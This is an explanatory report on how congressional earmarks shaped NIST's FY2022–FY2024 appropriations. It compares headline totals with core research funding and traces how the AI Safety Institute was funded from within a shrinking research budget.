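# Congressional earmarks and NIST's research and AI budget, FY2023–FY2024

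## How NIST is funded and how earmarks enter its budget

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement science and technical standards. After an October 2023 executive order on AI, it also became home to the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Congress funds NIST one fiscal year (FY) at a time. A fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.

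Since FY2022, NIST's appropriation has included earmarks, sums that Congress directs to named outside projects at the request of individual lawmakers. They came to about $395 million in FY2023 and $303 million in FY2024. NIST passes this money to universities and other recipients and cannot spend it on its own laboratories. As a result, NIST's budget grew by nearly a fifth in FY2022 while funding for its laboratories rose very little.

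### The agency and its accounts

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and gave it its present name in 1988, when it added help for manufacturers to the agency's work on measurement. In *The National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a Congressional Research Service overview, Sargent (2022) counted about 3,000 employees and 3,500 guest researchers and associates. NIST has two campuses, in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado.

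Much of what NIST produces helps other people do their work. A company that tests the purity of a chemical can check its instruments against a NIST reference material, a sample whose properties NIST has measured precisely. NIST sells 28,000 units of these materials and handles more than 7,000 calibration orders a year, according to *Welcome to NIST*, a set of slides for earmark recipients (Kimball and Teske, 2026). Its AI work similarly produces tests, benchmarks and voluntary guidance. In the FY2022 budget agreement (Congressional Record, 2022), Congress told NIST to spend at least $31 million on AI research and measurement and to continue developing a framework for managing AI risks.

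The annual money arrives in three accounts:

- Scientific and Technical Research and Services, the research account, pays for the laboratories and the AI work.
- Industrial Technology Services pays for two outside programs. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership is a network of centers that advise smaller manufacturers in every state and Puerto Rico, and Manufacturing USA is a group of research institutes.
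- Construction of Research Facilities, the construction account, pays for building and repair on NIST's own campuses.

The construction account has also paid for buildings at other institutions. Sargent notes that it funded university research facilities through competitive grants from FY2008 to FY2010, and that in some years it funded projects Congress had picked by name.

NIST also runs the semiconductor program of the CHIPS Act of 2022, for which Congress gave the Commerce Department $50 billion. That money is separate from the regular annual appropriation and is not included in NIST's yearly totals.

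### What an earmark is, and how the practice came back

The Senate formally calls earmarks "congressionally directed spending", and the House calls them "community project funding". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 4,963 such projects worth $9.1 billion across the federal government in FY2022.

That budget was the first to contain earmarks after a moratorium of about a decade. Jeffrey Mervis told the history in a March 2022 story for *Science*, which Portside reposted as *Rise in Defense Spending Means Smaller Increase for Science*. Congress banned earmarks in 2010 and revived them in 2021 under rules meant to curb excesses. Research institutions have never agreed about them. Critics object that earmarks bypass merit-based project selection, while supporters say they level the playing field and let institutions meet pressing needs.

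The new rules apply mainly to lawmakers who request earmarks. Members had to post their requests online and certify that they had no financial interest in the projects, HSToday reported. Projects also need demonstrated community support, and the money generally goes only to non-profits or governments, according to NIST's page on its earmark program, *Congressionally Identified Project Program (CIPP)* (2026).

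### From a lawmaker's request to a NIST grant

One of the FY2022 earmarks gave the University of Southern Mississippi $5 million to set up a calibration services laboratory jointly with industry. Such an earmark begins as a request to the appropriations subcommittee that writes NIST's budget. The subcommittee opens only certain accounts to earmarks and sets conditions for each. The Senate CJS Subcommittee's undated *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS) Subcommittee Guidance* allows earmarks in NIST's research account for "standards-related research and technology development" but not for construction. A calibration laboratory fits that description better than most projects do.

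If the subcommittee agrees, the project appears in a table in the explanatory statement, which accompanies the appropriations act and explains how agencies are to use the money. The entry for Southern Mississippi lists the recipient, a short project title and an amount. Above the table, Congress orders NIST "to provide the amounts listed" and to exercise the same oversight as it would with any other external partner.

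NIST has almost no discretion over earmarked money. The general rules in U.S. Congress' *Division B--Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022* (2022) bar an agency from cutting or redirecting a listed project without the prior approval of the House and Senate appropriations committees. Without that approval, NIST could not, for example, spend the $5 million on its own calibration services instead.

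The university still has to apply because NIST can pay an earmark only through a grant agreement, which requires an application, according to NIST's *CIPP FAQ*. Under the current procedure, NIST contacts each recipient, holds webinars and publishes a notice of funding opportunity. The notice stays open for 30 days, and only recipients designated in the law can respond. The application must match the proposal that the lawmaker's office received. NIST staff then review its technical soundness and merit, but it does not compete with other proposals.

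An agency will probably withhold the money at this point if the recipient is ineligible or the project does not meet the grant program's requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Implementing Congressionally Directed Spending* (2024). This rarely happens. Federal agencies together committed 99% of FY2022 earmark money by the deadline, and the rest went unused because recipients had closed, withdrawn or declined the funds. When an application has problems, NIST works with the recipient and, if necessary, the congressional sponsor to fix them.

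Committing earmark money takes most of a year. President Biden signed the FY2022 act on 15 March 2022, and the Commerce Department planned to commit its earmark money between September and December, according to GAO's *Tracking the Funds* (2022). A research-account grant then usually runs for one or two years, with financial and progress reports every six months.

NIST supervises building projects more closely. Under its *2026 Congressionally Identified Construction Grant Program Notice of Funding Opportunity (NOFO)* (2026), recipients report every quarter, and NIST can audit a project or halt it if the recipient does not meet the terms. NIST keeps 1% of each building earmark for administrative costs. The office for research-account earmarks lists three staff members, who rely on NIST's grants office and on technical representatives from elsewhere in the agency. The office had 239 projects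 to handle in FY2026, compared with 20 in the research account in FY2022.

### Why an earmark uses up money that others could have had

Earmarks come out of the same limited total as the rest of discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress must approve every year. In some years, the limit on that total is written into law. One set of legal caps ended with FY2021. Party leaders negotiated the totals for FY2022 and FY2023, and the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 imposed new caps for FY2024 and FY2025.

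The appropriations committee of each chamber then divides its total among twelve subcommittees. The Commerce, Justice, Science subcommittee receives one fixed sum to cover all the agencies in its bill, and members can formally object to a bill that exceeds it. In July 2021 the House committee approved a bill that divided $81.3 billion among these agencies, according to *Appropriations Update* (2021), a newsletter from Lewis-Burke Associates, a firm that represents universities in Washington. The total had fallen to about $75.8 billion when the final act passed in March 2022.

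If the subcommittee adds $60 million for a university building, its fixed sum does not grow, so $60 million less is available for everything else in the bill.

A subcommittee that wants to fund a building through NIST's budget can take the money from NIST's own research, but it can also take it from federal prisons, a space mission or the weather service. NIST's whole appropriation in FY2022 was about 1.6% of the Commerce, Justice, Science bill, and most of the money goes to far larger agencies. The FY2024 bill totaled $83.5 billion, according to *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (James, 2024). Of that, $37.5 billion went to the Justice Department, $33.9 billion to the science agencies, chiefly NASA and the National Science Foundation, and $10.8 billion to the entire Commerce Department. The final figures do not show which program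 would otherwise have received the money for a building.

Earmarks for other agencies in the bill also draw on the same sum. In FY2022 the Justice Department's Byrne grants for local law enforcement included $184.7 million in earmarks. NASA, a much bigger agency than NIST, had only $22.7 million for 21 projects, by GAO's count. NIST had $163.2 million, about two-thirds of all the earmark money in the Commerce Department, though it had a quarter of the department's earmarked projects.

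The Senate guidance suggests why so much earmarked money goes to NIST. Of the six accounts in the bill that accept earmarks, only NIST's construction account is meant for constructing buildings. The accounts at NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration exclude construction, as do the Byrne grants and NIST's own research account. A senator who wants this bill to pay for a new university science building therefore has to use NIST's construction account, even if the building has nothing to do with measurement.

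### FY2022: up 19%, or up 3%

FY2022 shows how much NIST's headline budget figure can differ from the money for the agency itself. The table, in millions of dollars, combines figures from Sargent, the Congressional Record and *NIST Budget*, an analysis for the American Institute of Physics (Ambrose, 2022).

| Account | FY2021 | FY2022 | Earmarks in FY2022 | FY2022 without earmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
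| Research | 788.0 | 850.0 | 37.6 | 812.4 |
| Industrial technology | 166.5 | 174.5 | 0 | 174.5 |
| Construction | 80.0 | 205.6 | 125.6 | 80.0 |
| Total | 1,034.5 | 1,230.1 | 163.2 | 1,066.9 |

NIST's total appropriation rose by $195.6 million, or 18.9%. The base budget, which excludes earmarks and funds NIST's own programs and facilities, rose by $32.4 million, or about 3%. Core research money, meaning the research account minus its earmarks, rose by $24 million, also about 3%. Consumer prices rose by roughly 8% in 2022, so the laboratories lost buying power even though the agency's total budget grew.

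Congress gave NIST $80 million for its own construction, the same as the year before, and put $125.6 million into buildings elsewhere. The agency estimated its backlog of maintenance and modernization at $834 million, Ambrose reported, and water pipes in Maryland were leaking tens of thousands of gallons a day.

Three of those buildings took $97 million, well over half of all the earmark money in NIST's budget:

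- University of South Alabama: $60 million to renovate and enlarge the laboratories of its medical school
- Missouri State University: $20 million for its Ozarks Health and Life Science Center
- Fort Hays State University, in Kansas: $17 million to renovate its Forsyth Library

The first of these alone was nearly double the $31 million minimum that Congress set for NIST's AI work. Ambrose judged that many of the largest projects had little direct relevance to the agency. Some of the small ones were directly relevant, such as $950,000 for equipment for JILA, a physics institute at the University of Colorado that NIST helps to support. Most recipients were universities, but the list also included $10 million for an aviation center for the Burlington Technical Center and $200,000 for a defense industry alliance.

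Earmarks do not explain all of the gap between NIST's funding and the roughly $1.5 billion the Biden administration had requested. Other science agencies also received less than requested. The National Science Foundation, which has no account on the Senate subcommittee's earmark list, received a 4% increase after the administration had sought 20%. COSSA's *Congress Finally Agrees on FY 2022 Funding, Mixed Bag for Science* attributes the smaller increases to a late agreement to spend more on defense.

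Mervis reports in *Science* that Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama was central to that agreement. Shelby, the senior Republican on the Senate appropriations committee, insisted that defense and civilian programs receive equal dollar increases. Biden had proposed a 16% increase for civilian programs, and they got 6.7%. In the same bill, Shelby won a $50 million earmark for a permanent endowment at the University of Alabama to recruit and keep science and engineering faculty. A higher education lobbyist told Mervis that using an earmark for an endowment was unheard of. The endowment is not among the 27 projects in NIST's budget. NIST's largest earmark did go to Alabama, but Mervis does not mention it.

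Mervis also reported that NIST would get nearly 8% more for in-house research. That figure matches the growth of the whole research account, from $788 million to $850 million, so it includes $37.6 million that NIST had to give to others rather than spend in-house.

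## The FY2023 and FY2024 budgets, account by account

In FY2023 Congress more than doubled the earmarks in NIST's budget and raised the rest of the agency's funding by about 16%. In FY2024 it cut both, reducing earmarks from $394.8 million to $303.0 million. Construction received about 84% of the earmarked money in FY2023, but about 74% went to the research account in FY2024. Because of this shift, the research account grew by 13% in FY2024 even though the laboratories had less to spend.

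The table is in millions of dollars and draws on an appropriations summary that NIST (2024) published after both budgets were final. It excludes one-time supplemental funds.

| | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research account | 850.0 | 953.0 | 1,080.0 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 37.6 | 62.5 | 222.8 |
| Core research money | 812.4 | 890.5 | 857.2 |
| Industrial technology account | 174.5 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
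| Construction account | 205.6 | 462.3 | 168.0 |
| Earmarks in the construction account | 125.6 | 332.3 | 80.2 |
| Repairs to NIST's own buildings | 80.0 | 130.0 | 87.8 |
| Total appropriation | 1,230.1 | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 |
| All earmarks | 163.2 | 394.8 | 303.0 |
| Base budget | 1,066.9 | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 |

For FY2024, the $1,080.0 million research account included $222.8 million of earmarks, which left $857.2 million for core research. Adding $212.0 million for industrial technology and $87.8 million for repairs gives the base budget of $1,157.0 million.

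### FY2023: growth for outside projects and for the laboratories

The FY2023 earmarks went to 65 projects, according to AIP's *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023), a review by the American Institute of Physics. The major ones included:

- University of Alabama: $45 million for a high-performance computing facility for water research
- Marion Military Institute, also in Alabama: $35 million for a mathematics and science building
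- University of Kansas: $28 million to plan and build a cancer research facility
- University of Missouri: $20 million for a "next generation" research reactor

The two Alabama projects received a fifth of all the earmark money. Alabama is the home state of Senator Shelby, who negotiated the final budget with the committee's chair, Patrick Leahy, just before both retired (Thomas, Ambrose and Peterson, 2022, *Congress Wraps Up Science Budgets for Fiscal Year 2023*).

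The Missouri project shows that some of this spending had little to do with NIST's own needs. The Biden administration had asked for $45 million in the Energy Department's budget for a new university research reactor, and Congress provided none of it. The earmark then put $20 million for a university reactor into NIST's budget. NIST's own research reactor had been offline since a refueling error caused a radiation incident in February 2021. The agency requested an extra $10 million to complete repairs and satisfy regulators, and Congress allowed up to $5 million.

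AIP judged many of the new projects tangential to NIST's core mission, though some matched its work on quantum information, advanced manufacturing and standards.

NIST's own programs also received more money that year. Core research funding rose by $78.1 million, or 9.6%, about three times the growth rate of FY2022. Congress told NIST to spend at least $54 million on quantum information science and to add at least $4 million to an AI budget of about $34 million. Funding for repairs rose from $80 million to $130 million, more than the administration had sought. The Manufacturing USA budget more than doubled, to $37 million.

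NIST's total appropriation grew by $397.2 million in FY2023. Earmarks made up 58% of the increase, and the agency's own programs and buildings made up the rest. Thomas and colleagues wrote that the return of earmarks in FY2022 had "impinged" on an otherwise large increase. In FY2023 the increase was large enough for both earmarks and laboratory funding to grow.

AIP puts core research funding in FY2023 at $930 million, about $40 million more than NIST does. AIP describes its figure as excluding earmarks and supplemental funds, but NIST received $40 million of supplemental funds for disaster-related work that year, and AIP probably included that money by mistake.

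### FY2024: a larger research account with less for research

The total appropriation fell by $167.3 million in FY2024. Cuts to earmarks made up $91.8 million of that, or 55%. Funding for repairs to NIST's buildings fell by $42.2 million and funding for core research fell by $33.3 million, while the industrial technology account stayed level.

Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (March 2024) reported the $303 million total and found that senators alone had set aside $218 million. The story did not mention that earmarks had fallen 23% from the year before.

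Construction earmarks fell by $252.1 million in FY2024, but research earmarks rose by $160.3 million, to more than three and a half times their FY2023 level. Earmarks made up about a fifth of the research account, up from a fifteenth in FY2023. The account grew by $127.0 million because the increase in earmarks exceeded the $33.3 million cut to core research.

The Computing Research Association (CRA) lists that rise as 13.3% in its *FY24 Budget Update* and warns that earmarks make year-to-year comparisons very difficult. By its figures, the House and Senate had each proposed about $1.02 billion for the account, some $60 million less than the final amount. CRA does not separate out the earmarks in the House and Senate bills, so one cannot tell from its figures whether core research lost funding in the final negotiations.

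NIST's summary can mislead in a similar way. It includes research earmarks in a line called "Standards Coordination & Special Programs" and gives their amount in a footnote. That line rose from $172.2 million to $319.0 million, which could suggest that funding for standards work nearly doubled. Without the earmarks, it fell from $109.7 million to $96.2 million, or 12%. The line for laboratory programs, which contains no earmarks, fell from $763.3 million to $743.5 million, or 2.6%. These two reductions make up the whole $33.3 million cut.

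NIST officials used the figures without earmarks when they explained the budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides from June 2024, described earmarks as "pass through" money and showed the research program falling from $890 million to $857 million. Up to $10 million of the $857 million was for starting the AI Safety Institute. Following instructions from Congress, NIST planned to keep funding for many subjects, including quantum information, cybersecurity and forensic science, at FY2023 levels, so the savings had to come from other work.

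Funding for building repairs was cut by a much larger percentage, 32%, to $87.8 million. According to Szakal, recurring annual costs would use $54.6 million of that, leaving about $33 million for projects such as replacing underground utilities and keeping water out of buildings. The maintenance backlog was more than $1 billion.

The research earmarks included $5.5 million for the University of Southern Mississippi, which had also received money for a calibration laboratory in FY2022. Mississippi's senators, Cindy Hyde-Smith and Roger Wicker, requested the new grant for a laboratory to validate and certify sustainable materials, according to *Sustainable Materials Validation and Certification Lab*, an entry in the earmark database of the advocacy group Citizens Against Government Waste. Senate aides told Axios that other projects included research centers, science equipment for universities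 and biopharmaceutical equipment.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2024 Extramural Construction Grants* lists these building projects, among others:

- University of Maine System: an analytical laboratory, an aquaculture workforce center and a forest biomaterials center
- Kansas State University Salina: an aerospace innovation and training hub
- KU Innovation Park, in Kansas: a national security innovation center
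- Washington State University: a hot cell facility, which has shielded chambers for handling radioactive material

Altogether, the FY2024 construction earmarks came to $80.2 million, about as much as the two large Alabama projects had received the year before.

### Why the published cuts range from 6% to 12%

Published estimates of the FY2024 cut differ depending on whether they count earmarks and supplemental funds. FedScoop's *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases* put it at nearly 12%, and CRA put it at 10.4%. *Many Science Agencies Cut in Final FY24 Budget* (Ambrose, 2024) reported an 8% fall in the base budget, while NIST's figures give 6.1%.

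The supplemental funds came from the FY2023 spending package, which included $67 million of one-time money for NIST. Of this, $27 million was for manufacturing programs and $40 million for disaster-related work. Thomas and colleagues explained that lawmakers found such supplements convenient because the money did not count against agreed spending limits. When a supplement is not renewed, the agency's budget cut can appear larger.

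The table shows the amounts, in millions of dollars, that match each percentage.

| Reported change | FY2023 | FY2024 | Earmarks | $27 million supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 12% (FedScoop) | 1,654.3 | 1,460.0 | Included | Included |
| 10.4% (CRA) | 1,627.3 | 1,460.0 | Included | Excluded |
| 8% (Ambrose) | 1,259.5 | 1,157.0 | Excluded | Included |
| 6.1% (from NIST's figures) | 1,232.5 | 1,157.0 | Excluded | Excluded |

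CRA used rounded totals, and the exact figures give 10.3%. FedScoop and Ambrose do not explain which FY2023 totals they used, but their percentages are consistent with an FY2023 budget that includes the $27 million for manufacturing. The Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* states that it includes the same $27 million.

The 6.1% figure best describes the change in NIST's regular funding for its own work. Ambrose's 8% also includes the loss of the FY2023 supplement, which affected manufacturing programs. For the laboratories, the relevant figure is the 3.7% cut in core research funding.

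Earmarks can also make a proposed increase look like a cut. The main text of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2024) reports that President Biden's FY2025 request of $975.0 million for the research account was $105.0 million, or 9.7%, less than the $1,080.0 million that Congress provided in FY2024. A footnote excludes the $222.8 million of earmarks from the FY2024 amount, which makes the same request an increase of $117.8 million, or nearly 14%.

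### The dispute over the baseline

Congress had cut the research account at least twice before, although a Democratic staffer on the House Science Committee told FedScoop that it never had. According to Sargent, the account fell from $357.1 million in FY2003 to $336.5 million in FY2004, or 5.8%, and from $515.0 million in FY2010 to $507.0 million in FY2011, or 1.6%. An earlier edition of Sargent's overview, which Wendy Schacht wrote in 2013, also describes both cuts but puts the first at 5.5%.

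These older figures cover the whole account, including any earmarks, so the small drop in FY2011 may partly reflect the earmark moratorium that began around then. The FY2004 cut is harder to explain this way, and it was larger in percentage terms than the FY2024 cut. A narrower version of the staffer's claim is true. From FY2012 to FY2023, the account grew every year except FY2017 and FY2019, when it stayed level.

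A Senate Republican aide replied that the account had received a large increase in FY2023 and was still above its FY2022 level. That is correct even without earmarks, since core research money was $44.8 million (5.5%) higher in FY2024 than in FY2022. But consumer prices rose roughly 8% over the same period, so the money bought less.

### Requests and targets

The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that also funded the semiconductor program, set annual targets through FY2027 for research, industrial technology and construction in NIST's regular budget. These targets are authorizations, which state how much Congress may provide, but NIST receives money only when Congress appropriates it.

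The next table compares those targets and the president's requests with what Congress provided for NIST itself, in millions of dollars. The FY2023 requests and both years' targets come from Sargent, and the FY2024 requests come from NIST's *President's FY 2024 Budget Request To Congress*.

| | FY2023 request | FY2023 target | FY2023 without earmarks | FY2024 request | FY2024 target | FY2024 without earmarks |
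|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 975.0 | 979.1 | 890.5 | 995.0 | 1,047.6 | 857.2 |
| Industrial technology | 372.3 | 372.4 | 212.0 | 374.9 | 404.0 | 212.0 |
| Construction | 120.3 | 200.0 | 130.0 | 262.1 | 200.0 | 87.8 |
| Total | 1,467.6 | 1,551.5 | 1,232.5 | 1,632.0 | 1,651.6 | 1,157.0 |

In FY2023, the base budget was 16% below the request and 21% below the target. By FY2024, it was about 30% below both, because the request and the target had risen while the base budget had fallen.

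With earmarks, NIST's total appropriation in FY2023 exceeded both the request and the target. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that it was $103 million above the target with earmarks and $292 million, or 19%, below it without them. In FY2024 earmarks put the research account $32.4 million above its target, but core research funding was $190.4 million short.

The industrial technology account, which had no earmarks, had some of the largest shortfalls. In both years, it received 43% less than the administration requested. Most of the requested increase was for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose budget stayed at $175 million in FY2024.

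For FY2024 the administration also asked for $128.6 million in new spending on NIST's buildings, including $50 million to modernize the Gaithersburg utility plant and $30 million to replace heating and ventilation systems. The request followed a National Academies report that found decaying buildings were delaying research, damaging expensive equipment and making staff less productive. But Congress provided less for repairs than it had in FY2023.

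For the research account, the administration requested $104.5 million more than the FY2023 core funding. Of that increase, $68.7 million was for new initiatives, including $20 million each for cybersecurity and privacy and for AI, quantum information and other emerging technologies. The remaining $36 million or so was apparently meant to cover the rising cost of existing programs. NIST had to absorb those higher costs with $33.3 million less than the year before.

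## What the FY2024 budget meant for NIST's staff and AI work

After the $33.3 million cut to core research in FY2024, NIST froze hiring, reduced the number of students and postdoctoral researchers, and cut grants to universities. Its AI work stayed on schedule, and no published account names an AI project that NIST dropped. But Congress gave the new AI Safety Institute no extra money, so it had to draw on the same shrinking budget as the laboratories. In May 2024, NIST was spending only $6 million on the institute.

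### New AI duties

In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance to help organizations identify and reduce the risks of their AI systems. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave the agency further tasks with deadlines. By the 270-day mark in July 2024, NIST had issued final documents on generative AI, secure software development and international AI standards, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024).

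The administration announced the AI Safety Institute two days after the order. The institute was to test advanced models before companies released them and develop ways to measure specific dangers, such as a model's usefulness for cyberattacks or for making chemical and biological weapons. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, told Congress that the agency was working with more than 200 companies, researchers and civil society members on AI safety (Locascio, 2024, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*).

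An executive order can assign work to an agency but cannot appropriate money for it. The order came a month into FY2024, when NIST was operating under a continuing resolution, a law that funds agencies at about the previous level until Congress passes new appropriations. The Congressional Research Service notes that such resolutions can delay or cancel planned research. Congress did not pass NIST's FY2024 budget until March 2024, more than five months into the fiscal year.

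### "Up to" $10 million, from within the research account

In a January 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, two Democratic and two Republican senators asked appropriators for $10 million to establish the institute. They expected NIST to use the money to hire staff, speed up work on testing environments and fund joint research, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024).

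The final budget allowed "up to" $10 million. FedScoop reported that this came out of NIST's existing appropriation and was not the additional money the lawmakers had sought. The four senators praised "$10 million in initial funding" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was clearer about the terms in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*, where he kept the words "up to" and called the money a down payment.

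"Up to $10 million" set a maximum but no minimum, so NIST could spend much less on the institute and still follow the instruction. The FY2023 instruction, by contrast, required at least $4 million for AI on top of about $34 million. Core research funding grew enough that year to cover the increase and leave about $74 million for everything else.

NIST had no budget growth to draw on in FY2024. The table compares, in millions of dollars, what would have happened if Congress had added $10 million with what actually happened. It assumes all of the institute's spending was new.

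| | Core research money | Institute | All other research | Change in other research from FY2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | 890.5 | 0 | 890.5 | |
| FY2024 if Congress had added $10 million | 867.2 | 10.0 | 857.2 | −33.3 (3.7%) |
| FY2024 with $10 million from within | 857.2 | 10.0 | 847.2 | −43.3 (4.9%) |
| FY2024 with $6 million from within | 857.2 | 6.0 | 851.2 | −39.3 (4.4%) |

Every dollar NIST spent on the institute therefore added a dollar to the cut to its other research. A House Science Committee staffer had warned FedScoop in March that other areas of research could be cut.

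In July 2024, the Technology Modernization Fund, which is separate from NIST's appropriation, awarded the Commerce Department $10 million to support the institute's growth, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). That was more than NIST had been spending on the institute two months earlier.

### The hiring freeze and the lost grants

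Locascio told the House Science Committee on 22 May 2024 that, because of the budget, NIST had to "stop hiring and filling gaps", according to FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024). Taylor (2024), in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*, reported that the agency had also reduced its numbers of students and postdocs and scaled back some programs.

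The losses Locascio named were in electric vehicle, clinical and biological standards. Axios reported that NIST let go of students and postdocs working in these fields, while FedScoop's account of the same hearing mentions only pauses in expanding the work. Neither gives the number of people affected.

Permanent staff had kept their jobs up to that point. But House Republicans were proposing a further 6% cut for FY2025, and Locascio told the committee that NIST would have to consider staff reductions if it passed.

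Because the budget arrived so late, NIST looked for savings in money it had not yet committed, such as grants, contracts and travel, instead of in salaries. It explained this in written answers to the committee's questions, completed late in 2024 (NIST, 2024). Grants and similar awards accounted for $12.3 million of the $33 million reduction, or 37%.

The largest cut that NIST identified by name was $3.8 million for the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, a consortium led by Iowa State University. The center develops statistical methods and software for judging forensic evidence, and it was about to give some of its tools to practitioners. NIST had funded it for nine years and canceled funding for the tenth and final year, a decision the agency attributed solely to the budget. Most of the other $8.5 million in grant cuts came from awards that NIST had not yet made,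 so few recipients could identify money they had lost.

NIST also took money from cybersecurity research to meet a more urgent need at the National Vulnerability Database, which it runs and which organizations around the world use to find and fix known flaws in their software. The agency fell behind in processing new entries in February 2024, and it later made as much as $8.5 million a year available for the database from its reduced research budget. To free that money, NIST scaled back its work on standards and testing for government identity cards, limited grants to universities and sent fewer people to standards meetings.

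Budget problems explain at best part of the backlog. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed it on budget problems caused by repeated continuing resolutions, but according to a later report summarized by FedScoop, a processing contract had lapsed and NIST had no long-term plan for clearing the backlog. It grew from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, long after the agency had found extra money.

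NIST had planned to hold total funding for each of several subjects, including forensic science and cybersecurity, at FY2023 levels. This evidently did not protect every project within those subjects.

### How AI fared against other work

NIST protected AI to some degree at the expense of other programs. In its written answers, the agency said it had looked for savings while protecting fields that Congress had prioritized, including critical and emerging technologies. This left a limited number of programs that it could cut mid-year. Locascio's testimony lists AI among the critical and emerging technologies, along with quantum information and biotechnology.

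The institute also recruited senior people despite the hiring freeze, adding five members to its leadership team in April 2024. NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million to set up an AI research center in the same year that it canceled the forensic center's last payment.

AI was not the only protected field, so it cannot account for all of the pressure on the rest. Biotechnology was also on the protected list, but NIST told the committee that the cuts had left it unable to increase its investment there. No document shows money moving from a particular canceled grant to the AI Safety Institute.

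Locascio testified that NIST was on target to meet all of the executive order's deadlines. Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024) quotes her as saying that keeping up the pace without additional money for the institute would be "very, very tough." She had asked for separate funding so that the institute would not take money from other AI work, such as the risk framework and measurement research.

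The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's AI work but had the opposite worry, that the new responsibilities would draw attention away from its core programs. Both concerns arose because NIST's research budget was fixed, so the institute could grow only at the expense of NIST's other work.

### Buildings that interrupt research

Poor building conditions at NIST had begun to stop research. Locascio testified that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. In Gaithersburg, a calibration service used for homeland security, sterilization and radiation safety was out of operation because its building could not keep air conditions steady enough. Power failures and surges at a Boulder electronics laboratory damaged equipment or forced lengthy restarts. She cited a National Academies estimate that about 63% of NIST's research facilities did not meet federal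 standards for acceptable buildings.

The *Washington Post* reported similar problems in March 2024, based on interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees, officials and others. They described black mold, repeated blackouts, unreliable internet connections and floods, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of the story. The *Post* tied these conditions to NIST's new role in AI, but the examples in the summary concern the campuses in general and do not show that a leak or a blackout delayed a particular AI project.

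NIST estimated its backlog of deferred maintenance at over $1.1 billion in FY2023. The National Academies' estimate was $5 billion to $6.6 billion over 12 years, or about $420 million to $550 million a year, because it also covered modernization. Of that annual amount, $120 million to $150 million would go toward halting further deterioration. Congress provided $87.8 million for repairs in FY2024, less than the amount needed to halt deterioration.

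The FY2024 budget slowed the repairs but did not cause the decay, which had built up over decades. Congress raised the amount to $128 million in FY2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. That was still less than a third of the lower National Academies figure.

### AI money from FY2025 to FY2027

For FY2025 the Biden administration requested $50.0 million to carry out the executive order and develop the institute. Of this, $40.1 million was for the institute and $9.9 million for AI work in NIST's laboratories. NIST described the request as an increase of $41.7 million, which implies that it counted about $8.3 million as already in its budget. Axios reported a larger AI increase of $47.5 million.

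The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced that more than 80 organizations, companies and universities had asked Congress to fund the request in full. Congress instead held core research funding at its FY2024 level, so any growth in AI work again had to come from existing funding.

The next threat to the institute's staff came from the Trump administration, not Congress. According to Fortune (2025), Axios and Bloomberg reported in February 2025 on a plan to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The plan targeted probationary employees, who are usually in their first year of a federal job. The institute was little more than a year old, so its staff were probably especially exposed. Fortune described the institute as "effectively done for", but it survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year.

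The table lists the main AI amounts in NIST's budgets and requests. Some are minimums, some are maximums and some are requests, so they do not form a single trend.

| Fiscal year | Type of figure | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | Minimum for all AI work | About 38 |
| FY2024 | Maximum for the institute | 10 |
| FY2024 | Spending on the institute, as of May 2024 | 6 |
| FY2025 | Request for the executive order and the institute | 50.0 |
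| FY2026 | Minimum for all AI research | 55 |
| FY2026 | Maximum for CAISI | 10 |
| FY2027 | Request for CAISI | 28.0 |

For FY2026, Congress again set a minimum for AI funding. The explanatory statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, calls for "no less than $55,000,000" for AI research and measurement science and "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI. Congress had set the same maximum for CAISI's predecessor two years earlier. House members cited both FY2026 amounts in an April 2026 letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), in which they asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in FY2027.

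The minimum for AI spending rose by about $17 million from FY2023 to FY2024, while core research funding fell by $46.6 million. If NIST spent exactly the minimum in both years, funding for the rest of its research fell by about $64 million, or 7.5%.

The Trump administration's FY2027 request would widen that gap. It would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million and cut core research money from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, Szakal reported in June 2026. Research outside CAISI would lose about $132 million, or nearly 16%. CAISI would use its increase to test commercial AI systems for threats such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and to examine advanced Chinese models.

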